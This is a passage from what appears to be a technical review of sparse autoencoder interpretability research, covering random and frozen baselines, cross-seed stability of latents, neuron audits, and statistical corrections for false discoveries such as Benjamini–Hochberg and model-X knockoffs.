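Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 random latents from each SAE. To score a label, a language model read passages in which some tokens were marked, and used the label to judge whether the marks were on tokens where the latent fires. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

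On the largest Pythia model, label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The trained and random versions were also much closer to each other in reconstruction quality than either was to the noise control. The gap in label scores between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who found that label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

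The noise control suggests that the scores come from the word vectors fed into the network. In a random network, every occurrence of "coffee" enters as the same vector, and each layer adds its output to that vector without erasing it. An SAE can therefore learn a latent that fires on "coffee" even though the network has learned nothing about coffee. The label "the word coffee" correctly describes this latent, so its high score is justified.

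Heap and colleagues found that trained and random models differed in how widely each latent's activation was spread across different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, it stayed low, and latents tended to fire on one token or a few. The label scores did not reflect this difference because a label for a single word is at least as easy to apply as a label for an idea.

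SAEs may be working correctly even on random networks. Language is already sparse, since most words and topics are absent from most texts, and a random network may preserve that structure. Heap and colleagues show with toy models that this can happen, and that random networks can also add sparse structure of their own, but they don't settle which explains their results.

The reply is a reasonable defense of the training method, but it doesn't help a blind search. If a latent accurately describes the input text but the network doesn't use it, the search has to exclude it as a false positive. The result is most worrying for candidates that fire on a single word, because those are the latents a random network can produce.

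This null is also limited because a random network predicts text so badly that it makes little sense to ask whether ablating a latent makes the predictions worse. The overlap therefore shows that label scores and reconstruction don't prove that features were learned, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from a successful ablation in a trained network.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues, whose synthetic data showed that good reconstruction can go with poor recovery, also tested SAEs on real activations. They used trained language models and randomized part of the SAE instead:

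- A frozen decoder keeps every decoder direction at its random starting value. The encoder still learns when each latent should fire.
- A soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, as long as its cosine with its random start stays at 0.8 or above.
- A frozen encoder fixes at random what each latent responds to. The SAE still learns the latent's threshold and its decoder direction.

The paper's summary reports that these baselines score 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Interpretability is the accuracy of the automatic labels. Sparse probing takes the single latent that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how well it classifies new ones. Causal editing is the score on RAVEL, the benchmark with the edit that moves Paris to Japan.

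No single baseline achieved all three results. The probing score comes from a frozen decoder and the editing score from a soft-frozen one. The full results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and 160 active per token, are less even:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
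| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Frozen decoder, directions spread evenly | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen decoder, directions spread like the activations | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The baselines also look closer to the trained SAE than they are, because the last two scores effectively start at about 0.5. Guessing gives 0.5 on sparse probing. The editing score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves the other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0 on the first part, about 1 on the second, and about 0.5 overall. On editing, the frozen decoder's gain over 0.5 is only about a quarter of the trained SAE's. At layer 19 of the same model, every version, including the trained SAE, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the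 benchmark could hardly be used to compare them there.

Korznikov and colleagues ran significance tests on two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3, with three seeds per SAE. The trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better at probing in 21 of 30 and at editing in 20 of 30. The baselines therefore do not fully match trained SAEs, but the gaps are alarmingly small. Even when the decoder is frozen with random directions, the best latent for a concept classifies examples almost as well as the trained SAE's best latent.

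The researchers attribute the probing result to the size of the dictionary, since among tens of thousands of latents, a few will track almost any concept by chance. The encoder probably also contributes, because it is still fully trained when the decoder is frozen, and it determines when a latent fires, which is what probing and labeling depend on. Freezing the encoder had a much larger effect on interpretability. Only about 30% of the latents then scored above 0.7, while the soft-frozen SAE averaged 0.88.

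### What a soft-frozen decoder can still learn

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE on reconstruction and editing, so it matters how random its directions are. Korznikov and colleagues chose it after noticing that a normal SAE reached most of its final reconstruction quality within the first 5% of training, when most of its directions were still near their random starts. They calculate that the probability of an arbitrary feature direction lying within reach of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and they conclude that the soft-frozen decoder must be combining nearly random directions.

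The calculation shows that no latent can line up exactly with the feature, but a latent can still turn a long way toward it. A cosine of 0.8 allows a turn of 37 degrees. If **r** is the random start and **u** is any unit direction perpendicular to it, the latent can move to

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

and have a cosine of 0.6 with **u**. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about ±0.02.

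Several latents can do better together. Suppose *k* latents with nearly perpendicular starts all lean toward the same **u** and fire equally strongly. Their shared components add up, while their random components point in different directions and partly cancel. The cosine between their sum and **u** is

$$\frac{0.6k}{\sqrt{0.36k^2 + 0.64k}}$$

which is 0.6 for one latent and 0.92 for ten. With 160 latents active on each token, the SAE has room for such groups. The causal editing benchmark can also use them, because it learns which set of latents to exchange between Paris and Tokyo and doesn't edit one latent alone.

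The stricter versions in the table partly support this explanation. At a minimum cosine of 0.95, each latent can turn by only 18 degrees, but ten latents could still reach a combined cosine of 0.72, and the editing score stayed at 0.68. When the latents could not turn at all, the score fell to 0.56. So most of the editing performance seems to depend on learned directions, though each direction needs surprisingly little learning.

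The soft-frozen result therefore shows that a dictionary can do well on the usual benchmarks even if no single decoder direction closely matches a feature, but it doesn't show that SAEs learn nothing. This is a serious problem for a blind search, because its findings are individual latents. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and suggest that new designs should have to beat these baselines.

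Frozen SAEs could also supply better null controls for single latents. A frozen-decoder latent fires in a learned pattern but has a random direction, which is nearly the control that the Pythia ablation study lacked. Researchers could select these latents by enrichment and ablate them, just as they do with candidates.

### Retraining with another seed

If a latent exists only because of the SAE's random start, a second SAE trained from a different start probably won't contain it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with pairs of SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, with only the random seed changed.

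Latents have no natural order, so the researchers paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions, which determine what each latent responds to. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both runs and both cosines were at least 0.7.

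Two SAEs, each with about 33,000 latents and trained on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The share of latents without a counterpart fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Latents with good labels didn't always recur in the other SAE. One latent's label, which scored 0.865 out of 1, was about abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its nearest partner in the other SAE had a cosine of 0.10 and seemed to fire on short fragments of words, often in other languages. Shared latents had better labels on average, but a search in one dictionary would miss many readable latents that a search in another would find.

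Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training and an L1 penalty increased it. The effect of the L1 penalty agrees with Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 results.

The comparison works only if the two SAEs are initialized independently. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same random seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models. If directions stay fairly close to their initial values early in training, as Korznikov and colleagues observed, two SAEs with the same initialization may match partly because they started out the same.

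### How good a match chance can produce

A cosine of 0.7 can seem like a low bar when a latent has tens of thousands of possible partners. Suppose we compare one fixed vector with *m* random directions in *n* dimensions. The probability that a given direction has a cosine of at least *t* with the vector is at most $e^{-nt^2/2}$, so the expected number of directions above *t* is at most $m\,e^{-nt^2/2}$. Setting this to 1 gives a good estimate of the best cosine that chance will produce:

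$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 11.2}{2304}} \approx 0.1$$

for 73,728 directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. The expected number of random directions above 0.7 is below 10⁻²⁴⁰. Increasing the size of the dictionary hardly matters, because *m* enters only through the square root of its logarithm. Even a million directions would give only about 0.11.

However, this calculation assumes that directions are spread evenly over the space. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and an SAE has to put more of its dictionary along those directions. If all the variation were spread evenly over 100 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine of a little over 0.4 with a vector in that space. If instead half the variance lay along one axis, a random direction drawn from that distribution would typically have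 a cosine of about 0.55 with its closest match among the others, because both would point partly along that axis. About three in ten would pass the 0.7 threshold.

That is an extreme case, but the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied had most of their variance along one direction. Comparing an observed match with the chance level of 0.1 would be very misleading for such layers. A better null draws random directions with the same covariance as the activations, meaning the same spread along every direction. Korznikov and colleagues did this for one version of their frozen decoder, and it raised the variance explained from 0.43 to 0.57 even though no directions were learned.

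### Why some latents don't come back

A latent may fail to reappear in another SAE because it was noise, or because the other SAE divides the same part of the activation space differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried to distinguish these cases by training 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it.

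The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents were stable (reappearing at least 95% of the time), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing at most 5% of the time). These figures are more encouraging than those of Paulo and Belrose, but the model and dictionary size were different, and a match didn't require the encoder directions to agree. Longer training lowered the unstable share only to about 8%, where it levelled off.

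Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and responded to more superficial properties of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic explanations, against 11.3% for stable latents. When the researchers removed random groups of latents from the SAE's reconstruction, removing stable latents did much more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones.

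This can be true even though Delisle and Tan found that most of the GPT-2 latents with the largest effects failed to recur, because they looked at the 50 latents that did the most damage when removed one at a time, while Gerasimov and colleagues averaged over large random groups. Removing several latents together may also preserve some of the balance between them that removing one upsets. Stability is therefore a useful sign on average, but a latent with a large ablation effect isn't necessarily stable.

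To explain the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Each SAE recovered the plane, but the directions of its latents within the plane varied with the seed.

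The unstable latents of GPT-2 may behave similarly. Their directions had an effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors uses) of about 59–65% of the space, compared with 80–81% for stable latents. The directions that best summarized one SAE's unstable latents also described those of the others well, though some of this agreement is unavoidable, because a subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of a random vector's squared length. Better evidence comes from a classifier trained on one SAE to recognize unstable latents from their decoder directions. It worked nearly as well on another SAE, with an F1 score of around 0.7, even though only about one latent in ten was unstable.

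When the researchers trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the share of latents that were stable across seeds fell sharply, but automatic labels could still score highly. A latent that recurs across seeds is therefore less likely to be a pattern that a random network can produce. A search could also use several dictionaries from the start. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed duplicates and built a new SAE from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal SAE.

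### More training data

A dictionary can reach good benchmark scores long before its latents settle. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens' activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used the same strict definition of a shared latent as Paulo and Belrose, with these results on Gemma-2-2B:

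| Training tokens | BatchTopK latents shared with the reference | ReLU latents shared with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction was close to the reference even at 5 million tokens, and several benchmark scores didn't improve steadily with more data. So an SAE with only 2% of the reference's latents could look about as good. In one example, a latent from the small SAE had a label about cancer and other medical topics, while its partner in the reference was about code, mathematical expressions and lists.

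Even the 29% may be too high. In two of the three examples that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same index number in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from independent random weights, and the researchers say they varied only the data within each comparison. Some latents may therefore have matched because they started from the same weights.

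### Whether matched latents have the same effect

Two latents can have similar directions and still fire on different inputs, so removing them can change the network in different ways. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors. Li ablated a latent, separately ablated its match from an SAE with another seed, and compared the changes in the network's output. If $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the change from the first ablation and $\boldsymbol{\delta}'$ the change from the second, the pair passes when

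$$\frac{\sum \lVert \boldsymbol{\delta}' - \boldsymbol{\delta} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \boldsymbol{\delta} \rVert^2} \le 0.25$$

with both sums taken over the test images. A match with the same kind of effect at half the strength would just pass.

| Network and layer | Latents in each SAE | Average number active | Matched pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% |
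| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% |

The pass rate was highest for the smallest and sparsest dictionary, which agrees with what Paulo and Belrose found for directions. The settings also differ in layer and network, so the table can't show which difference matters most.

Almost no control pairs passed. Li matched each latent with one from an SAE with random decoder directions, and none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. Li also shuffled the matches among the trained latents, and again none passed. Both controls are weak, because an unrelated direction has almost no chance of producing nearly the same change. In two of the three settings, Li ran a harder test using SAEs trained on random data with the same covariance as the real activations, and one of 5,120 pairs passed.

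The results also show how loose the usual matching threshold is. At the edited layer, before any later processing, the same error equals

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where *c* is the cosine between the decoder directions, *ρ* is the cosine between the two latents' activations across the images, and *r* is the ratio of their overall activation sizes. Even with the most favorable *r*, the error can't fall below $1 - (c\rho)^2$. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore has an error of at least 0.51, double the limit, even if both latents fire in exactly the same pattern. To reach 0.25, the product *cρ* has to be at least 0.87. This simple formula predicted the outcome of the full test incorrectly for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

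Li's results also cast doubt on the idea that unstable latents are different choices of directions within a shared subspace. If that were the whole explanation, a weighted combination of latents from the second SAE might reproduce the effect of a latent that has no single match. Li fitted such combinations using all the latents in the second SAE. In each setting, at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 weakly matched pairs passed. Two SAEs may cover the same subspace but divide up the inputs so differently that no fixed combination of latents from one can reproduce the effect of a latent from the other.

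These were image networks, and each SAE was trained on only 4,000 images, or about a million vectors at most. In the experiments of Ghosh and colleagues, recurrence depended strongly on the amount of data, so larger training sets might raise the pass rates. For a candidate from a blind search, it is worth repeating the ablation with its match in another SAE, because a similar direction doesn't guarantee that the effect will recur.

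### The network's own neurons

Neurons are a useful comparison for a whole dictionary because they are already part of the network. An SAE's features depend on its sparsity rule, and a second training run can produce different ones, but neither changes the network's neurons. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because most neurons seemed uninterpretable. If neurons are interpretable, SAEs need some other advantage to justify their extra assumptions.

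On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued for this in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which the newsletter thezvi quotes at length. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is apparently either the positive or the negative direction of a neuron's activation. The essay describes similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

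Cammarata thinks researchers mistook related meanings for unrelated ones. In one language model, a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A frontier model had a neuron that fired on "pr", on some encoded web addresses and on some Bengali text. When decoded, the addresses contained "pr" words. The best-known example is a neuron in an early image model that responds to both cats and cars. Cammarata reinterprets this neuron as a detector of V shapes.

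Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, disagrees about how much this changes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He said it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look to him like neurons with multiple meanings. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports his concern that understanding some of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture.

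The standard matters because counts have differed widely. In 2023, Cammarata's earlier project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Using newer AI tools, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The model is the same, so the change comes from the tools and the standard, and thezvi warns that the jump from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports a different kind of count, where people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35% of a model's neurons, or 60% after a change to the model's design.

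A flexible enough reader may find a common theme in any collection of passages. The interpretation of the cat and car neuron avoids some of this danger because it makes predictions about other images. The neuron also responds to fox faces and pool tables, but not to a Doberman's face or a snail's shell. For the claim about 90% of neurons, the natural null would be to run the same audit on a randomly initialized copy of Qwen3-32B, the kind of control Heap and colleagues used for SAEs. Another would be to mix passages from different neurons and count how often the auditor still finds one main job.

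Even a well-controlled audit would show only what makes the neurons fire. A neuron can't be an artifact of a dictionary, but researchers still need ablations to learn what the network uses it for. A list of single-neuron meanings could also omit a concept spread over many neurons.

Researchers could compare neurons and latents in the same model. Karvonen (2026) released *Qwen 3 32B BatchTopK SAEs*, which includes an SAE with about 65,000 latents for layer 32 of Qwen3-32B. A fair comparison would use the same labeling procedure and ablations, with edits of equal size, on the SAE's latents and the neurons of nearby layers.

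## Controlling false discoveries across thousands of candidates

Even a well-designed test sometimes passes a meaningless candidate by chance. This does little harm when researchers test one latent, but in a blind search they may test thousands, and the false positives can then outnumber the real findings.

Suppose a search has 10,000 candidates, and 100 of them have a real effect. The test has 80% power, meaning it detects 80% of real effects, and a 5% false-positive rate. It will pass about 80 of the 100 real candidates and 495 of the 9,900 others, so only about 14% of the candidates that pass will have a real effect.

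The share of passing candidates that are real depends heavily on how many real ones were in the starting list. If 1,000 of the 10,000 candidates were real, the share would be 64%, and if 5,000 were real, it would be 94%. The Pythia ablation study started from a list with many real candidates. Of its 405 latents, 183 passed a cutoff that a latent with no effect should pass about 2.5% of the time. Even if none of the 405 had an effect, only about 10 would pass by chance, so chance probably accounts for no more than about 6% of the 183.

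### Two standard corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With 10 tests and a 5% limit, a candidate needs a p-value of 0.005 or less to pass. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the candidate has no effect.) This keeps the chance of any false pass across all 10 tests at or below 5%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, published in 1995, limits the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false findings among those reported. If *m* candidates have no effect, about *m* × *p* of them will have p-values of *p* or less by chance. If *k* candidates in total have p-values that low, the estimated false share is *mp*/*k*. Keeping this at or below a chosen rate *q* gives the rule:

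1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *k*-th p-value with *kq*/*m*.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is at or below its limit.
4. Accept that candidate and every candidate above it.

Here is the procedure on ten invented p-values, with *q* = 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Within its limit? | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Both |
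| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | Both |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | Yes | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No | Neither |
| 7 | 0.090 | 0.035 | No | Neither |
| 8 | 0.210 | 0.040 | No | Neither |
| 9 | 0.480 | 0.045 | No | Neither |
| 10 | 0.760 | 0.050 | No | Neither |

Without a correction, six candidates would pass at 5%. Two pass with Bonferroni and five with Benjamini–Hochberg. The third candidate's p-value is above its own limit, but the candidate still passes Benjamini–Hochberg because the fifth candidate's p-value is within its limit.

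Both corrections reduce power. In the search with 10,000 candidates, Bonferroni lowers the p-value limit to 0.000005. If the 100 real effects are all the same size and measurement errors follow a normal curve, the search then finds only about 4 of them. Benjamini–Hochberg finds about 11, with an average of less than one false pass. Getting back to 80% power under Bonferroni would take about 3.7 times as much test data.

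The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. SAE latents overlap in complicated ways, so their tests may not meet either condition. A stricter version holds under any dependence between tests, but for 10,000 tests it divides *q* by about 9.8. The guarantee also applies only to the full list of accepted candidates. If researchers accept 200 latents and then write about the 10 with the most striking labels, the share of false discoveries among those 10 could be much higher.

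### How many null draws a claim needs

For steering and ablation, researchers often get p-values by comparing a candidate with random directions. If *b* of *K* random directions have an effect at least as large as the candidate's, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{K+1}$$

Each 1 counts the candidate itself. If the candidate is no different from the random directions, it is equally likely to have any of the *K* + 1 ranks, so it ranks first with probability 1/(*K* + 1), which is also the smallest p-value the test can give.

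With 20 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just low enough to test one candidate at the 5% level. Among 1,000 meaningless candidates, about 48 would beat all 20 directions. A Bonferroni correction for 1,000 tests requires a p-value of 0.00005 or lower, which takes at least 19,999 random directions.

A common mistake is to report *b*/*K*, which gives a p-value of zero when no draw beats the candidate. In *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, Phipson and Smyth (2010) give the example of testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each. About 30 genes will have a p-value of exactly zero even if none has any effect, and no correction for multiple testing can remove them because zero is below every significance threshold.

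Benjamini–Hochberg needs fewer null draws per candidate when many candidates are real. With 999 draws per candidate, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, which a candidate gets by beating every draw. In a search over 1,000 candidates at a 5% false discovery rate, the procedure can accept the candidates with that p-value if there are at least 20 of them. With only 20 draws per candidate, at least 953 of the 1,000 would have to beat every draw.

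Researchers can reuse one set of 20,000 random directions for every candidate if all the edits have the same length and use the same prompts. They run the network once per direction and prompt, then score the saved outputs for each candidate. This doesn't work for nulls that they have to match to each candidate separately. Fitting a normal curve to 20 draws and reading off a tiny p-value isn't a safe shortcut, because 20 draws are too few to check whether the curve is right so far out in the tail.

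Another option is to compare the best candidate with the best that chance produces across the whole dictionary. For each of their 200 reshuffles, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen recorded only the largest difference among about 32,000 latents. The largest difference in the real data exceeded all 200 of these maxima, which gives a p-value of 1/201 and needs no further correction for the number of latents. The same maxima can be used to test the other latents, and any latent whose difference reaches or exceeds all but nine of them has a corrected p-value just under 0.05.

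Latents with large, variable activations tend to set the maximum, so the test may miss a real difference in a latent with smaller activations. Shuffling individual texts also treats them as independent, but the experiment had 100 answers to each prompt, and answers to the same prompt are probably similar. If, at the extreme, all the answers to each prompt were identical, chance differences would be roughly ten times larger. The average maximum would then be about 14, still less than half the observed value of 31.55.

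*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the formula is exact for shuffled data. One is that each random shuffle is effectively different from the others and from the original arrangement. If researchers allow repeats, the formula's p-value is slightly too large, which does not add false discoveries.

### Why the best candidate looks better than it is

Corrections determine which candidates pass, but they don't make the measured effects accurate. If 1,000 latents have no effect at all and every measurement has a standard error of 1, the largest measured effect will be about 3.2 on average. Researchers who pick that latent and report the same measurement will report an effect that doesn't exist.

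Measured effects are exaggerated for real candidates too, and stricter corrections make the exaggeration worse. In the 10,000-candidate example, the average measured effect of the 80 real candidates that pass at 5% is about 12% too large. For the 4 that pass under Bonferroni, it is about 77% too large, because an effect of that size passes the stricter threshold only when noise inflates its measurement.

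The remedy is to measure the effect again on data not used for selection. A complete search needs three separate sets of text: one for training the SAE, one for choosing candidates and their concepts, and one for testing them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used this three-way split. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts to select latents and a separate 1,755 to measure effects. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) ranked latents on one set of data and re-evaluated them on another.

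Testing on separate data also reduces the number of comparisons to correct for. Trying 50,000 tokens as the possible concept for each of 6,144 latents takes over 300 million comparisons, and some will look impressive by chance. Once this search has produced one concept for each of 150 latents, testing those concepts on new text takes only 150 comparisons.

Retesting candidates on fresh data can remove most false discoveries, even without a strict correction. If researchers repeated the original 5% test on new data for the 575 candidates that passed it, about 64 real candidates and 25 false ones would pass again. The share of real findings would rise from 14% to 72%.

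Researchers should keep each article whole when they separate selection data from test data, because tokens from the same article resemble each other. If the researchers in the Pythia study had split the article full of "Townsend" between the two sets, a quirk of that article could have looked like a replicated finding. Test data also becomes less useful each time researchers revise their method after seeing the results.

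Splitting the data makes each set smaller, which helps explain why so many concepts in the Pythia study were too rare to test. A search for features that respond to rare situations would need a much larger test set.

### Knockoff copies of latents

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, took another approach to false discoveries by comparing each latent with an artificial counterpart. The method, model-X knockoffs, comes from *Panning for Gold* (2016) by Candès, Fan and colleagues. It tests which of many variables help predict a label, without calculating p-values.

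A knockoff is an artificial set of activations for one latent. Swapping it with the original must leave the joint distribution of all the latents and knockoffs unchanged. The researcher generates it without using the labels, so it contains no information about them beyond what the original latents provide.

Shuffling a latent's activations would not be enough. A useless latent that often fires together with a useful one will seem to predict the label. Its shuffled copy will not, because shuffling destroys the correlation between the two latents, so the useless latent will beat its copy. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014), which introduced the original form of the method, warns that shuffled copies can lead to extremely poor control of false discoveries.

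Enkhbayar applied knockoffs to an SAE with 32,768 latents at layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The data were 4,096 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which labels movie-review sentences as positive or negative. Estimating the correlations requires more sentences than latents, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation, under 2% of the dictionary.

The copies came from a formula that is exact if the activations follow a multivariate normal distribution. Let *X* be the table of activations, with a row for each sentence, a column for each latent, and each column's average subtracted. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the latents, *S* a diagonal matrix with the same number *s* in every diagonal entry, and *U* a table of random normal noise. The copies are

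$$\tilde{X} = X(I - \Sigma^{-1}S) + UL^{\top}, \qquad LL^{\top} = 2S - S\Sigma^{-1}S$$

Each copy then has the same variance as its original and the same covariance with every other latent. Its covariance with its own original is lower by *s*. A larger *s* makes the copy easier to tell apart from the original, but *s* can't exceed twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. (An eigenvalue of Σ measures how much the data vary along one direction.)

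Next, Enkhbayar trained a logistic regression to predict sentiment from all 512 latents and their 512 copies. An L1 penalty pushed unhelpful coefficients toward zero. The statistic for latent *j* compares the size of its coefficient with that of its copy:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

A useful latent should usually beat its copy and have a positive $W_j$. For a useless latent, positive and negative values are equally likely. The number of latents at or below −*t* therefore gives an estimate of how many useless ones are at or above *t*. The threshold is the smallest *t* for which

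$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\max\left(1,\ \#\{j : W_j \ge t\}\right)} \le q$$

With *q* = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 latents passed. The formula implies that at most 11 latents were at or below −0.158. This imbalance is the main evidence that the procedure found something, because useless latents should fall about equally on both sides of zero.

The 1 in the numerator sets a minimum on the number of findings. At *q* = 0.1, at least 10 latents must be above the threshold, even if none are strongly negative, so the method could never report three real latents by themselves.

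### Do SAE latents meet the assumptions?

Enkhbayar writes that the method makes no assumptions about normality, but acknowledges in the abstract that the copies rely on a normal (Gaussian) approximation. The approximation is poor for SAE latents, which are zero on most inputs and never negative. For example, the latent ranked third was active on only 5.2% of inputs and had an average activation of 0.161. A normal variable with the same mean and variance would be negative at least 40% of the time. A copy made with normal noise is therefore easy to tell from a real latent, which violates the requirement that latents and copies be interchangeable.

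Other work on knockoffs suggests that this could be serious, but isn't always. *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018) reports a simulation with data from a mixture of three normal distributions, in which copies from a single normal distribution gave a false discovery rate of about 56%, compared with 18% for valid copies. *Rejoinder* (2019), a reply to commentators on a genetics paper, describes knockoffs as typically quite robust in practice. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) proves that small errors in the assumed distribution do limited harm, but its result for normal copies assumes that the data are normal. *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (2025) gives conditions under which approximate copies still control false discoveries in large samples, though the guarantee for samples of any size no longer holds.

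None of this establishes the actual false discovery rate for the 129 latents, but researchers could measure the rate for this kind of data. They could keep the real activations, choose 50 latents at random, generate artificial labels from those 50 alone, and count how many of the others the method selects. *Knockoffs for the mass* describes a similar check on other data sets.

A different problem arises when two latents carry nearly the same information. The smallest eigenvalue of Σ is then close to zero, so *s* has to be tiny and each copy is almost identical to its original. The *Rejoinder* describes a simulation in which normal knockoffs had no power for this reason. Enkhbayar added a small constant to the diagonal of Σ, which keeps *s* at 0.004 or above, but that could still be very small for a latent with a large variance. Redundancy also affects what counts as a finding, because the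 method tests whether a latent helps predict the label once the other 511 are available, and neither of two exact duplicates does.

Enkhbayar's other evidence is weaker than it appears. The selection itself guarantees a gap in $W_j$ between the selected latents and the rest. The average $W_j$ of the selected latents was 5.4 times the average size of $W_j$ among the rest, and the standardized difference (Cohen's *d*) was 1.79, but selecting the top quarter of values drawn from normal noise would give a ratio of about 2 and a Cohen's *d* of about 2.7. The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% was measured on its training sentences, so it may partly reflect overfitting.

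The method limits false findings among the latents it selects, but not the number of real ones it misses, so it can't support Enkhbayar's further conclusion that 75% of the examined latents don't carry information about sentiment. Some useless latents are also expected to score lower than their copies by chance, so a strongly negative $W_j$ doesn't show that a latent is misleading, contrary to Enkhbayar's suggestion.

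Even perfect knockoffs would control only false claims about which latents are associated with the label. The labels describe what human readers thought of the sentences, not anything Pythia did. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the selected latents need not be causally important, and Guo and colleagues note that this kind of selection does not test the effect of intervening on a latent. To control false claims about effects, researchers can calculate a p-value for each latent's ablation and apply Benjamini–Hochberg to these p-values.

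### Correction and replication in UNMASK

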